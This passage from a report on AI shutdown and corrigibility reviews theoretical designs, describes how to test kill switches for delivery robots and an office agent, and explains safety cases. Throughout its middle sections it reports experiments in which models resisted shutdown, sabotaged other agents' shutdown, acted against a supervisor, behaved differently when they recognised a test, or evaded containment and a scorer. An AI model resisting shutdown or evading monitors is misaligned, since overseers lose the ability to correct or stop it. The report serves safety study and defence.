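The theorem makes this precise under six assumptions. Most of them require the agent to choose consistently, for example by never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. One is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

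In Benavoli and colleagues' summary, the second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. The third is that a patient agent, one that values the future, may accept a loss now to influence the button later. For instance, the office agent might neglect today's invoices to obtain an administrator's password that it won't need until next month.

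Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that considers this evidence may come to prefer stopping. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason not to tamper with the shutdown button after they had asked. Defenders of the argument would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them. The objection is convincing for an agent that has just been told to stop, but it is less reassuring about a patient agent, which could weaken the stop mechanism long before anyone gives the order.

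Thornley's remedy is to give the agent incomplete preferences: it has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one or the reverse. For example, a robot would prefer making 12 deliveries in an eight-hour shift to making 10, but would have no preference between either of these and making 3 in a two-hour shift.

Having no preference between two options is more stable than being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will prefer whichever option gains a small reward, such as one more delivery. An agent with no preference still has none after the reward is added, so small rewards can't lead it to delay a stop.

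In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The training rewards it for choosing randomly between the game lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever length it chooses.

The researchers measure the randomness with a score called neutrality, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each game length. An agent that chooses equally between two lengths scores 1, while one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. A second score, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

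Thorstad objects that this usefulness score doesn't show a loss, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An agent that always lengthens the game gets 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, but with two equally likely lengths the loss is never more than half of the larger amount. An operator can avoid much of this loss because the agent has to choose between lengths only if it can influence its own shutdown. The robots' stop unit gives the driving software no such influence.

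Incomplete preferences also have a theoretical drawback. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that a common type of incomplete preference conflicts with the combination of two plausible rules for choosing between gambles. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Negative Dominance requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another should prefer at least one result of the first to some result of the second. A designer who gives an agent this type of preference has to give up one of the rules, which may make the agent's choices under uncertainty harder to predict.

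### Giving the stop priority over every task

Benavoli and colleagues explain why an ordinary reward won't work for the simpler idea of rewarding obedience so heavily that it outweighs any task. Suppose a robot gets 50 points for obeying a stop order and 20 for each delivery. Obeying is worth more than two deliveries but less than three, and enough deliveries will outweigh any finite reward. If the reward is infinite, every obedient plan is worth infinity, so the robot can't tell a good route from a bad one.

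The proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot compares two plans by obedience first, and by deliveries only if they are equally obedient. No number of deliveries can then justify disobeying, but the robot can still choose the better of two equally obedient routes.

Such a ranking is difficult to learn from examples, because the robot should prefer stopping when someone has ordered a stop and running when nobody has. Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 training examples people preferred the robot to keep running, and the records omit whether anyone had ordered a stop. The model will learn to prefer running in every case, which will give the robot an incentive to block stops. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers build in the priority of the stop and let the agent learn only the ranking of tasks. They leave how to implement this to future work.

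Absolute rules also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might prohibit driving, because every journey carries some risk. They think a shutdown rule is easier to follow, since the order is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a stop order may arrive over a weak signal. If any increase in the chance of obeying, however slight, takes priority over every delivery, the robot might stay near a radio mast all day and deliver nothing.

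*Absolutist AI* (2023) also points out that an agent with an absolute duty still has a motive to look for loopholes in it, so designers must define the duty precisely and train the agent to adopt it. For example, the office agent could schedule tomorrow's payments and then obey a stop order to the letter.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi adds further objectives between the stop and the task. His agent has five, in descending order of importance:

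1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

He first proves that no single ordinary reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, rewrite its own reward, or reach states that people consider catastrophic but that the reward scores positively. Separate objectives avoid the problem if their weights are far enough apart.

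For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the five weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 2 × 73 = 146 points. The agent could gain at most 145 points elsewhere by acting: 84 from truthfulness, 41 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task. It would gain nothing for keeping the off switch usable, because waiting already does that. The agent therefore always scores higher by waiting.

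This result covers a single decision. Nayebi extends it to agents that take many steps and create other agents, provided that each new agent receives the same five objectives. The extension also requires γ, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, to be below 0.1. This is because one safety margin in the proof can be at most *w*, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, but must exceed 2*S*γ/(1 − γ), where *S* is more than 4.5*w*. The limit on γ is very restrictive. An office agent taking five steps a second would effectively ignore anything more than a second away, so it would have little reason to plan against a stop.

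Even where the proof applies, the agent is inconvenient to use, because its best policy is to ask before every action. The office agent would send its supervisor 300 requests a minute. The supervisor could approve actions in batches, but would then examine each one less carefully.

### An agent that aims for its own shutdown

Conitzer discusses making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second choice. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an off switch sits between the two. A weak agent can't reach the switch, so it does its work. An agent that becomes capable enough to be dangerous escapes the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

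For example, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as the agent visits it, and tell the agent the address. If the agent gained unrestricted internet access, it would first visit the page and shut itself down.

According to Conitzer, this design prevents a dangerous agent only if several conditions hold. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 10, an agent can escape from the inner sandbox above 5, and it becomes dangerous at 8. The developers must test a version between 5 and 8, that version must escape and press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If one update takes the agent from 4 to 9, they never test a version in that range. Real capabilities can't be put on a single scale, so the designers would also have to foresee every dangerous capability and make sure that it let the agent escape from the inner sandbox.

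The plan can fail in several other ways. Before shutting down, the agent might create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Earlier training to complete every task might lead it to postpone its shutdown. After each shutdown, its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox to get more work out of it, until the sandbox no longer protected anyone. Or they might come to depend on the agent, and it might then reach the switch.

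This agent also breaks the condition that an agent should not cause its own shutdown, which could be a problem if shutdown is triggered automatically. An office agent whose goal was to be shut off could attempt five bad payments within a minute to make the monitor close the proxy. To prevent this, the harmless switch would have to be easier to reach than any harmful way of getting stopped. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods and warns against relying on it alone.

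### Accepting a stop and accepting a change

An agent that accepts shutdown may still resist modification, because modification could leave it running with a different goal. A delivery robot that ranks outcomes by parcels delivered has a reason to oppose an update that would make it rank them by pedestrian safety, because the updated robot would deliver fewer parcels. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* treats this incentive to protect the present goal as something designers have to counteract.

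Under Thornley's incomplete preferences, a robot lacks a preference only between runs of different lengths. A modified robot can run for just as long as an unmodified one, so the robot may still prefer to keep its old goal. Conitzer's agent might likewise cooperate with any shutdown but resist an update that removed its goal of being shut down. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a better reason to accept both shutdown and updates, because it can treat a correction as information about what people want.

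An operator can often avoid the issue by stopping the agent before changing it, since an agent that is off can't interfere with its own files. This works less well for an agent that plans ahead, because it may resist the stop to prevent the change. Stopping the agent first also doesn't work for retraining, because the model has to run to produce the outputs that training uses to adjust its weights. Conitzer warns that imperfect training can produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective in its developers' tests but doesn't outside them.

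A corrigible agent might also protect its own corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a safety layer that makes the agent accept changes to its goals, and gives the agent an incentive to protect that layer. That incentive helps against an attacker, but if the layer has a fault, the supplier may need to replace it, and the agent has a reason to object. A signature check outside the model is a better way to decide whether an update is authorised.

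### What an update can undo

These proposals describe an agent with particular preferences or a particular way of learning, and an update may replace either. The table lists what each proposal implies about changes to the agent's goal, and how a later version could lose the property of not working against its own shutdown. Several entries are inferences from the definitions, because most of the proposals address only shutdown.

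| Proposal | Does the agent accept a change to its goal? | How an update could undo the property |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the goal | Yes, while it treats corrections as information | By making the agent more confident, or less trusting of people's judgement |
| Utility indifference | Only if designers also compensate it for changes | By changing the rewards without recalculating the compensation |
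| Interruptible learning | It disregards the possibility of a change | By using a training method that learns to avoid stops |
| Incomplete preferences | Not necessarily | By rewarding total output, which favours longer runs |
| Absolute priority for the stop | Only if designers give changes priority too | By replacing the ranking, unless it is stored where updates can't reach it |
| Goal of shutdown | It may resist losing that goal | By training the agent to finish its tasks first |
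| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Probably, since it acts only with approval | By altering the weights or the way the program scores each objective |

Even a supplier that tries to preserve the property may not know whether it has succeeded. Nayebi's guarantee, for example, allows for errors in the agent's learned scores, but it weakens quickly. Suppose the weights are much further apart than before, at 5,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1, and any irreversible effect lowers the score by at least half a point before weighting. If the learned score for waiting is wrong by 0.01 and everything else is perfect, the theorem guarantees only that the agent fails in at most 52% of single decisions. The real failure rate could be far lower.

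Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) give a more general reason for concern, which Thorstad explains and then criticises. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward that fits its training. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to one of nine states that it could keep returning to. If a reward makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the values of shutdown and any one of those states gives another reward that fits the training equally well. A patient enough agent will avoid shutdown under all nine swapped rewards, so at most one reward in ten favours shutdown.

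Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't have to work out afresh whether to take an unattended albino snake, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He is probably right that the assumption is too pessimistic for such models. The result still shows that good behaviour in training does not by itself determine what a new version will do in a situation training did not cover.

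Checking the new version has a theoretical limit too. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. Predicting whether the agent will misbehave would then require predicting whether any given program will finish, which is impossible in general. A check that covers a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a certificate for 10,000 actions would cover only 33 minutes of the office agent's work.

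### Whether corrigibility can replace an external stop

Part of the case for corrigibility is that it can do things an external stop can't. Closing the proxy cuts the office agent off, but does not reveal which tasks it left unfinished or where it started other programs. A corrigible agent could report both. If it met the broader list of conditions, it would also tend to repair a broken stop, and the agents it created would obey stop orders even if the firm didn't know they existed. This argument gets stronger as agents become more capable. An agent that can get around every barrier is safe only if it has no reason to try, so the money for a second stop might eventually be better spent on training.

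The opposing view is that a property delivered by an update should never be the only safeguard, because the update that causes an emergency may also remove that property. In the invoice example, false confidence led the agent both to pay false invoices and to stop asking about them. The firm could not have seen this by inspecting the update.

Even a perfectly corrigible agent does not help a firm if the stop command never reaches the agent or no employee is awake to send one. Theories of corrigibility assume that the shutdown button works as long as the agent leaves it alone. Nayebi's proof that his agent benefits people also assumes that they order a stop whenever continuing would do more harm than stopping.

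For the robots and the office agent, the second view seems right at present. Their external stops are affordable and work on any version of the model, while a supplier would have to demonstrate corrigibility again after every update. The firm can still benefit from an agent that cooperates. When someone orders a stop, the proxy can block payments and mail at once and give the agent a few seconds to list its unfinished tasks. The proxy then closes completely, whether or not the agent has answered.

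## Testing the kill path

A stop whose design looks sound can still fail because of a loose wire, a lapsed login or a dispatcher who has never opened the console. Both operators therefore need to test their stops before the system goes into service and regularly afterwards. It makes sense to start with single parts, where a fault is easy to locate and a failed test harms nobody. The operators can then test the whole path, first in good conditions, then in bad ones and with the people who would be on duty.

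### Testing each part

To test a robot's stop unit, a technician puts the robot on a stand with its wheels turning in the air, then triggers the unit by each route: the button, the radio command and five minutes without a signal. Each time, the technician should measure the voltage at the motors, because a relay's contacts can weld together and the unit may then report the relay as open while the motors still have power. The brakes need a separate test on a wet ramp. The technician should also check that the receiver rejects a command signed with the wrong key and a restart command recorded the day before.

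For the office agent, an administrator closes the proxy and tries one harmless action of each kind from the agent's server, such as an email to the firm's own address and a payment of one penny between two of the firm's accounts. All of them should fail. The administrator then tries to open an outside web page without going through the proxy. If the page loads, the firewall is letting traffic bypass the proxy, and closing the proxy won't block that route. Finally, the administrator uses the agent's own credentials to try to log in to the stop account, reopen the proxy and change the firewall. If every attempt fails, the model can't do these things with those credentials, whatever it outputs.

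### From the decision to the confirmation

Delays that each seem short can add up to a stop that is too slow. At 1.6 metres a second on wet leaves, a robot needs 1.28 metres to brake. If the console takes 0.4 seconds, the radio 0.5 and the stop unit 0.2, the robot travels 1.76 metres before it starts braking and stops after 3.04 metres, just over its limit. A test of the whole path on wet ground in a closed yard would reveal this.

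The test should start with a person telling the dispatcher that "the robot outside the chemist's" has to stop, since a passer-by wouldn't know its number. The dispatcher might then stop the wrong robot, which would count as a failure. The confirmation needs its own check, because a badly designed console may display "stopped" as soon as it sends the command. A technician can bypass the relay on one robot, still on its stand, so that the motors keep running, and then have the dispatcher order a stop. The console should report that the stop failed.

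The office agent's administrator can do something similar by leaving a harmless program running on the agent's server, perhaps one that writes the time to a file every minute. If the check after the stop doesn't find this program, it would probably also miss one that the agent had started.

Most of these trials can use a copy of the agent with a dummy mailbox and a test account at the bank. A copy may differ from the real system, so the firm should also stop the real agent occasionally, at a quiet hour and after an employee has taken over the mailbox. After every test, a second person should check that nobody has left a relay bypassed or a firewall rule open.

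### During an update, without the update channel and under load

A stop that works before and after an update may fail while the robot is installing it. If an installation takes five minutes and nothing responds to a stop command for 15 seconds of that time, a stop ordered at a random moment during the installation has a 5% chance of falling in the gap. A technician can find such a gap faster by deliberately ordering a stop during each stage: the download, the installation, the restart and the first minute afterwards. The stop unit should work at every stage, and the test confirms that it does. The technician should also leave the robot stopped until the installation finishes, to see whether the updater restarts it. For the office agent, the equivalent test is to close the proxy while an administrator installs a new version of the program and see whether anything reopens it.

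For the next test, the technician removes the robot's SIM card, blocks the supplier's server, and orders a stop. If the command turns out to depend on that server, it may fail, or it may wait in a queue, arrive an hour later when the connection returns, and halt a robot that someone has already repaired. The office agent's firm can block the supplier and its own login service at the office firewall, then try to close the proxy from a phone.

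Heavy load mainly affects commands to the whole fleet. If each robot's reply occupies the radio channel for 50 milliseconds and the robots reply one at a time, 200 replies take ten seconds. The robots may all have stopped long before the dispatcher can be sure of it. The operator can test this at 3 a.m., when the robots are parked at the depot and a fleet-wide stop inconveniences nobody. The office agent's proxy might refuse new requests under load but keep processing those already in its queue. The firm can check this by running a copy of the proxy at ten times the usual traffic, with every request addressed to dummy accounts.

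### A drill with the staff on duty

A working stop is no use if nobody orders it, as at the Massachusetts station, so a drill has to include noticing the problem and deciding to act. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and some drills should fall on a night shift or a public holiday.

In a drill, someone might telephone the dispatcher at 2 a.m. to report that a robot has run over a foot. An observer records when the dispatcher understood the report, when the order went out and when the robot stopped. Common failures are likely to be mundane, such as the dispatcher calling a manager for permission, waiting for a second report or finding the security key locked in a colleague's drawer. The office agent's drill should continue until an employee has paid an urgent invoice by hand, because the stop depends on that too.

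To avoid harm, the robot in the drill should be one in the yard, and another dispatcher should watch the real fleet. Everyone also needs an agreed phrase that means an emergency is real, or staff may treat an actual accident as part of the exercise. An outside observer has less reason to overlook a slow response. (California's governor signed an executive order in September 2026 that, according to Financial Express, wants independent bodies to verify shutdown mechanisms continually.)

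### How many trials a claim needs

If each test of the stop fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, the chance of 59 successes is just under 5%, so an operator who has seen 59 successes and no failures can claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 successes and no failures.

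| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | No-failure trials repeated weekly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 3,068 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 15,548 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 155,740 |

The operator has to set the number of trials before testing starts. Someone who keeps testing until the results look good enough will eventually get a run of successes, even from a mediocre stop mechanism. If the operator repairs a fault during testing, the count has to start again, because the earlier successes came from testing the faulty design.

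A stop must fail much less often than the claimed rate to pass the test reliably. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Drills produce far fewer trials. Twelve monthly drills without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 22%, and completing 59 drills would take almost five years, during which many of the staff would leave. The operator can get better evidence on part of the human task by having each dispatcher stop one parked robot at the start of a shift. With three shifts a day, that makes 1,095 trials a year. These trials test whether staff can use the console, but not whether they would notice an emergency.

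### When the count starts again

Any change to the stop, or to something it depends on, may invalidate the earlier trials. If the stop shares code with driving software that the supplier updates weekly, a cautious operator would repeat all 299 trials after each release, or 15,548 trials a year. These would take 518 hours at two minutes each, or about 2,590 hours at ten minutes each, which is more than one person works in a year. The repeated emergency braking would also wear out the brakes.

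The supplier might object that most releases don't change the code that stops the system. This objection is reasonable if nothing else can affect that code, but it is hard to show that nothing else can. The CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows, for example, contained no new code.

The weekly release doesn't change a separate stop unit, so the unit's test record stays valid. The operator still has to test the interface, where the unit and the robot affect each other. A new version might raise the robot's top speed, and the robot would then need more than 3 metres to stop even if the unit worked perfectly. Testing a stop from full speed on wet ground with each of the first four robots in a staged release would catch this. These tests add 208 trials a year to the original 299.

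The test record goes out of date as parts such as brakes wear. Patching the receiver restarts the test count for the receiver but not for the relay. The safety case should set out how often to repeat the tests, based on how quickly faults develop.

For the office agent, a script can close and reopen a copy of the proxy 299 times overnight, so the trials are easy to repeat after every patch. But the script doesn't test the employee or the phone they would use to order the stop.

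### What the count assumes

The formula treats the trials as independent. Suppose a technician runs 299 trials in ten days, and each trial's outcome depends almost entirely on that day's weather and radio conditions. The evidence is then closer to ten trials than to 299, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

If only one of the 200 stop units has a fault, such as a loose wire, testing 59 robots has about a 70% chance of missing it. The technicians should therefore test every robot at least once, which they can do while it charges at the depot.

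Trials also have to resemble real emergencies. Tests in a yard usually take place in dry weather, with full batteries and testers who are awake. Suppose one emergency in ten happens in conditions that the tests never include, such as a crowd whose phones interfere with the signal, and the stop fails half the time in those conditions. The real failure rate is then at least 5%, however many trials succeed in the yard. After a few hundred trials, it is probably better for the operator to vary the conditions than to run more of the same.

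An emergency caused by the AI itself is the hardest kind to simulate in a test. The trial count assumes that nothing interferes with the stop, and several groups of researchers have tested whether models interfere with it.

### Models that were told to finish a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, published the best-known experiment in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

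The rates fell when the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

These figures don't necessarily indicate a wish to survive, because the models had two conflicting instructions and may have given more weight to the task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, concludes that the setting allows too many other explanations to be convincing evidence of self-preservation. According to Thorstad, the team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared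 when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, although a model with a survival drive should have resisted more. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid such confusion by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

A model that carries on because it misread an order has still not stopped, but the reason for the resistance affects the remedy, since clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were instructed to comply.

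### Agents that protected other agents

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, appeared on 23 September 2026. It tested whether agents working together would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The researchers gave the agents no task that the shutdown would conflict with. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, the agents interfered in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

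etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), relaying a report by the German site Golem.de, explains that the agents only had to examine their surroundings. Interference became more frequent when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. It was rarer when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. Forbidding interference reduced the rate without eliminating it, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.

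Giving the agent an unrelated task almost stopped the interference. An agent processing invoices may therefore be less likely to interfere than an idle one in a laboratory, which makes 38.3% a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary office work. But the rate rose again when completing the task triggered the shutdown. A firm could create that situation by making one agent responsible for switching off others.

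An earlier study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz also found models protecting other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that many companies are starting to have one agent supervise another. If the office agent's monitor is a language model, the firm should regularly feed it recorded violations by the agent and count how many it reports. Conventional software or an employee should keep the power to close the proxy in any case.

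### Scenarios from ordinary work

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested Claude 4 in an invented office where a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it acted against the supervisor. One hand-written scenario can't show how common such behaviour is. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,500 workplace scenarios and kept the 1,396 that passed quality checks. Each of these put some pressure on the agent, gave it both a safe and a risky option, and contained no harmful request.

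Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents, using another language model as the judge. On average, the agents took a risky action in 20.9% of runs. The rate was lower, at 15.8%, in scenarios where the agents faced shutdown or new restrictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on shutdown in safety training.

The 15.8% includes any deception, leak of private data or other risky action in those scenarios, whether or not it affected the shutdown. It isn't the rate at which agents resisted being shut down, which the study did not measure. The result does give some reason to think that the threat of shutdown doesn't make agents behave unusually badly in everyday work.

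### Tests of newer models

*ShutdownMod* tested seven more recent models by inserting shutdown requests into 150 recordings of agents at work. Fifty recordings came from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with AI). The paper tested each model with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

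The model could verify a shutdown request by checking its digital signature. It failed a trial if it refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working. The failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid a shutdown request in the files or query results that the model read during its task. In the hidden-request test, the model failed if it stopped. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

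| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

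Much of the apparent resistance seems to be caution about who sent the request. Without signatures, Fable 5 disregarded nearly a quarter of genuine stop requests and almost all hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the hidden ones. Once Fable 5 could check a signature, its non-compliance fell to about zero.

On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so signatures don't explain all of the failures. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was almost finished, although their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

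The wording of the stop message also affected how often it failed. On SWE-chat, "Stop now" failed in 2.7% of trials overall and in 18.2% with Qwen, while a message that the team had cancelled the task failed in 0.3%. A firm that lets its agent tidy up before the proxy closes could try wording the stop message as a cancellation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each complied in all 3,000 of their trials on SWE-chat. If those trials were independent, they would support a failure rate below 0.1% for each model. But they came from only 50 sessions, and if a model reacted the same way throughout each session, they would support only a rate below about 6%. The right bound is probably between the two. The researchers allow for this by calculating their margins of error from whole tasks instead of single trials.

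### Artificial settings and models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so *ShutdownMod* used two other models to judge how likely each of its recordings was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the shutdown request included, recordings from the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, which averaged 0.81. The tested models might still notice clues that the judges missed.

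Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took a risky action in 21.25% of 400 scenarios when told its situation was real and in 18.75% when told it was a simulation. The gap is ten scenarios, which could easily be chance. But if models generally behave worse when they believe the consequences are real, laboratory tests understate the problem.

Other features of the tests could make the results too high or too low. Knecht's idle agents had little to do except investigate, which probably raised their rate. The *ShutdownMod* trials gave the model no chance to prevent a stop request from being sent, so an agent that would talk its operator out of ever ordering a stop could still get a perfect score. The goals also came from the prompt, so the trials can't show what a model would do to protect a goal it acquired in training.

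Perez argues that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows such behaviour outside the laboratory. The agents evaded their containment and an automated scorer, which is related to resisting a shutdown but not the same.

These experiments can't replace a trial of the external stop. *ShutdownMod* checked whether a model agreed to terminate, but not whether any process ended. The firm with the office agent can still use the method by inserting stop requests into recordings of the agent's work and replaying them whenever the supplier announces a new model. The replay doesn't execute any commands, so no invoice gets paid twice. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, the firm should use at least 59 different sessions, since replaying one session 59 times would mostly repeat the same test.

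## Making the safety case

A test shows how a stop behaved on one day in one yard. Before the robots go out, someone has to consider the tests alongside the wiring diagrams, the staff rota and some calculations, and judge whether the combined evidence is good enough. A safety case puts that judgement in writing so that other people can look for flaws in it.

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for developers of the most capable AI models, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on someone else's model, so a firm like the one that built the office agent would have to write a case on its own initiative.

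A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the brakes hold a robot on the steepest street it uses". Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as the results of tests on a ramp. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, here because the ramp is at least as steep as the street. If a new route included a steeper hill, even accurate ramp results would no longer show that the claim is true. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a fact, like the steeper hill, that would undermine a claim or its argument. Listing defeaters beforehand makes it harder to explain them away later.

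### A short case for the robot fleet

The top claim for the 200 delivery robots is that an authorised person can bring every robot to its safe state within the stated time, whatever the condition of the update channel.

Here, an authorised person means any dispatcher on duty. In the safe state, the wheels are still, the motor power is off, the spring brakes are holding, and the robot is harmless where it stands. The update channel may be working, halfway through an installation, disconnected or under an attacker's control.

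The stated time depends on the robot's speed. With a total delay of 1.1 seconds, a robot travelling at 1.6 metres a second on wet leaves went just over its 3-metre limit. At 1.5 metres a second, it travels 1.65 metres before the brakes act and about 1.13 metres while braking, so it stops after 2.8 metres and 2.6 seconds. The operator can then promise that the robot will stop within 3 metres and 3 seconds of the dispatcher's command, not counting the time the dispatcher needs to notice the problem.

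| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher can always order a stop | Staff rota, unannounced drills, a trial stop at the start of each shift | A security key locked in a drawer; a frozen camera picture |
| The order reaches the stop unit without using the update channel | Stops ordered with the robot's SIM card removed and the supplier's server blocked; a radio survey of every route | A radio mast that gets its orders over the same mobile network |
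| The unit stops the robot within 3 metres and 3 seconds | Full-speed stops on wet ground, voltage readings at the motors, brake inspections | Worn brakes, a steeper street, a higher top speed |
| Nothing sent through the update channel can alter the unit | Wiring diagram, inspection of a finished robot, attempts to write to the unit's memory from the driving computer | A maintenance cable left connected |
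| The robot is harmless where it stops | Records of collection times, an agreement with the tram company | A robot on the rails in front of a tram that has no room to brake |
| The dispatcher learns of any robot that has not stopped | Trials with the relay bypassed | A wheel sensor that reads zero while the wheels turn |

Looking for defeaters can expose gaps in the design. For example, if the dispatcher's console reaches the rooftop masts through the mobile company that also carries the updates, one outage could cut off both. Removing a robot's SIM card would not reveal this problem, because the masts would still be connected. To test for it, the operator also has to cut the masts' own connection. A mast that loses contact with the console should then stop sending its regular signal, so that the robots halt by themselves within five minutes.

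The top speed is a more serious gap, because the driving software enforces it and that software arrives through the update channel. A faulty or hostile update could let the robots travel at 3 metres a second, and they would need almost 8 metres to stop from that speed, even if the stop unit were unchanged. The stop unit has its own wheel sensor, so the operator can close this gap by having the unit cut the motor power whenever the robot exceeds 1.5 metres a second.

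The claim that a robot is harmless where it stops is the weakest of the six, because separating the stop from the updates doesn't prevent a robot from stopping on tram tracks. The operator could keep the robots away from tram lines, or describe the remaining risk in the safety case and ask the tram company to accept it.

### How often one stop unit fails when someone needs it

No stop unit works every time, so the safety case needs an estimate of the unit's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when a dispatcher uses it. The relevant failures are dangerous and undetected, meaning the unit can no longer stop the robot and nobody knows.

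Let λ be the number of such failures per unit per year, and *T* the number of years between proof tests. The values here, λ = 0.1 and *T* = 1, are illustrative, and an operator would need failure records for its own equipment. Assume that each test finds every fault and that a technician repairs it at once. The chance that the unit has failed unnoticed *t* years after a test is then about λ*t*, which rises from 0 to 0.1 over the year. If an emergency is equally likely on any day, the average is half the final value:

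Average probability of failure on demand = λ*T*/2 = 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05

(The exact figure is 0.048, because the formula slightly overstates the chance of failure.)

One emergency stop in 20 would therefore fail, and on an average day about 10 of the 200 robots would be driving with a failed stop unit. This makes the word "every" in the top claim hard to support, because if the units fail independently, the chance that all 200 robots obey a fleet-wide stop is 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 30,000.

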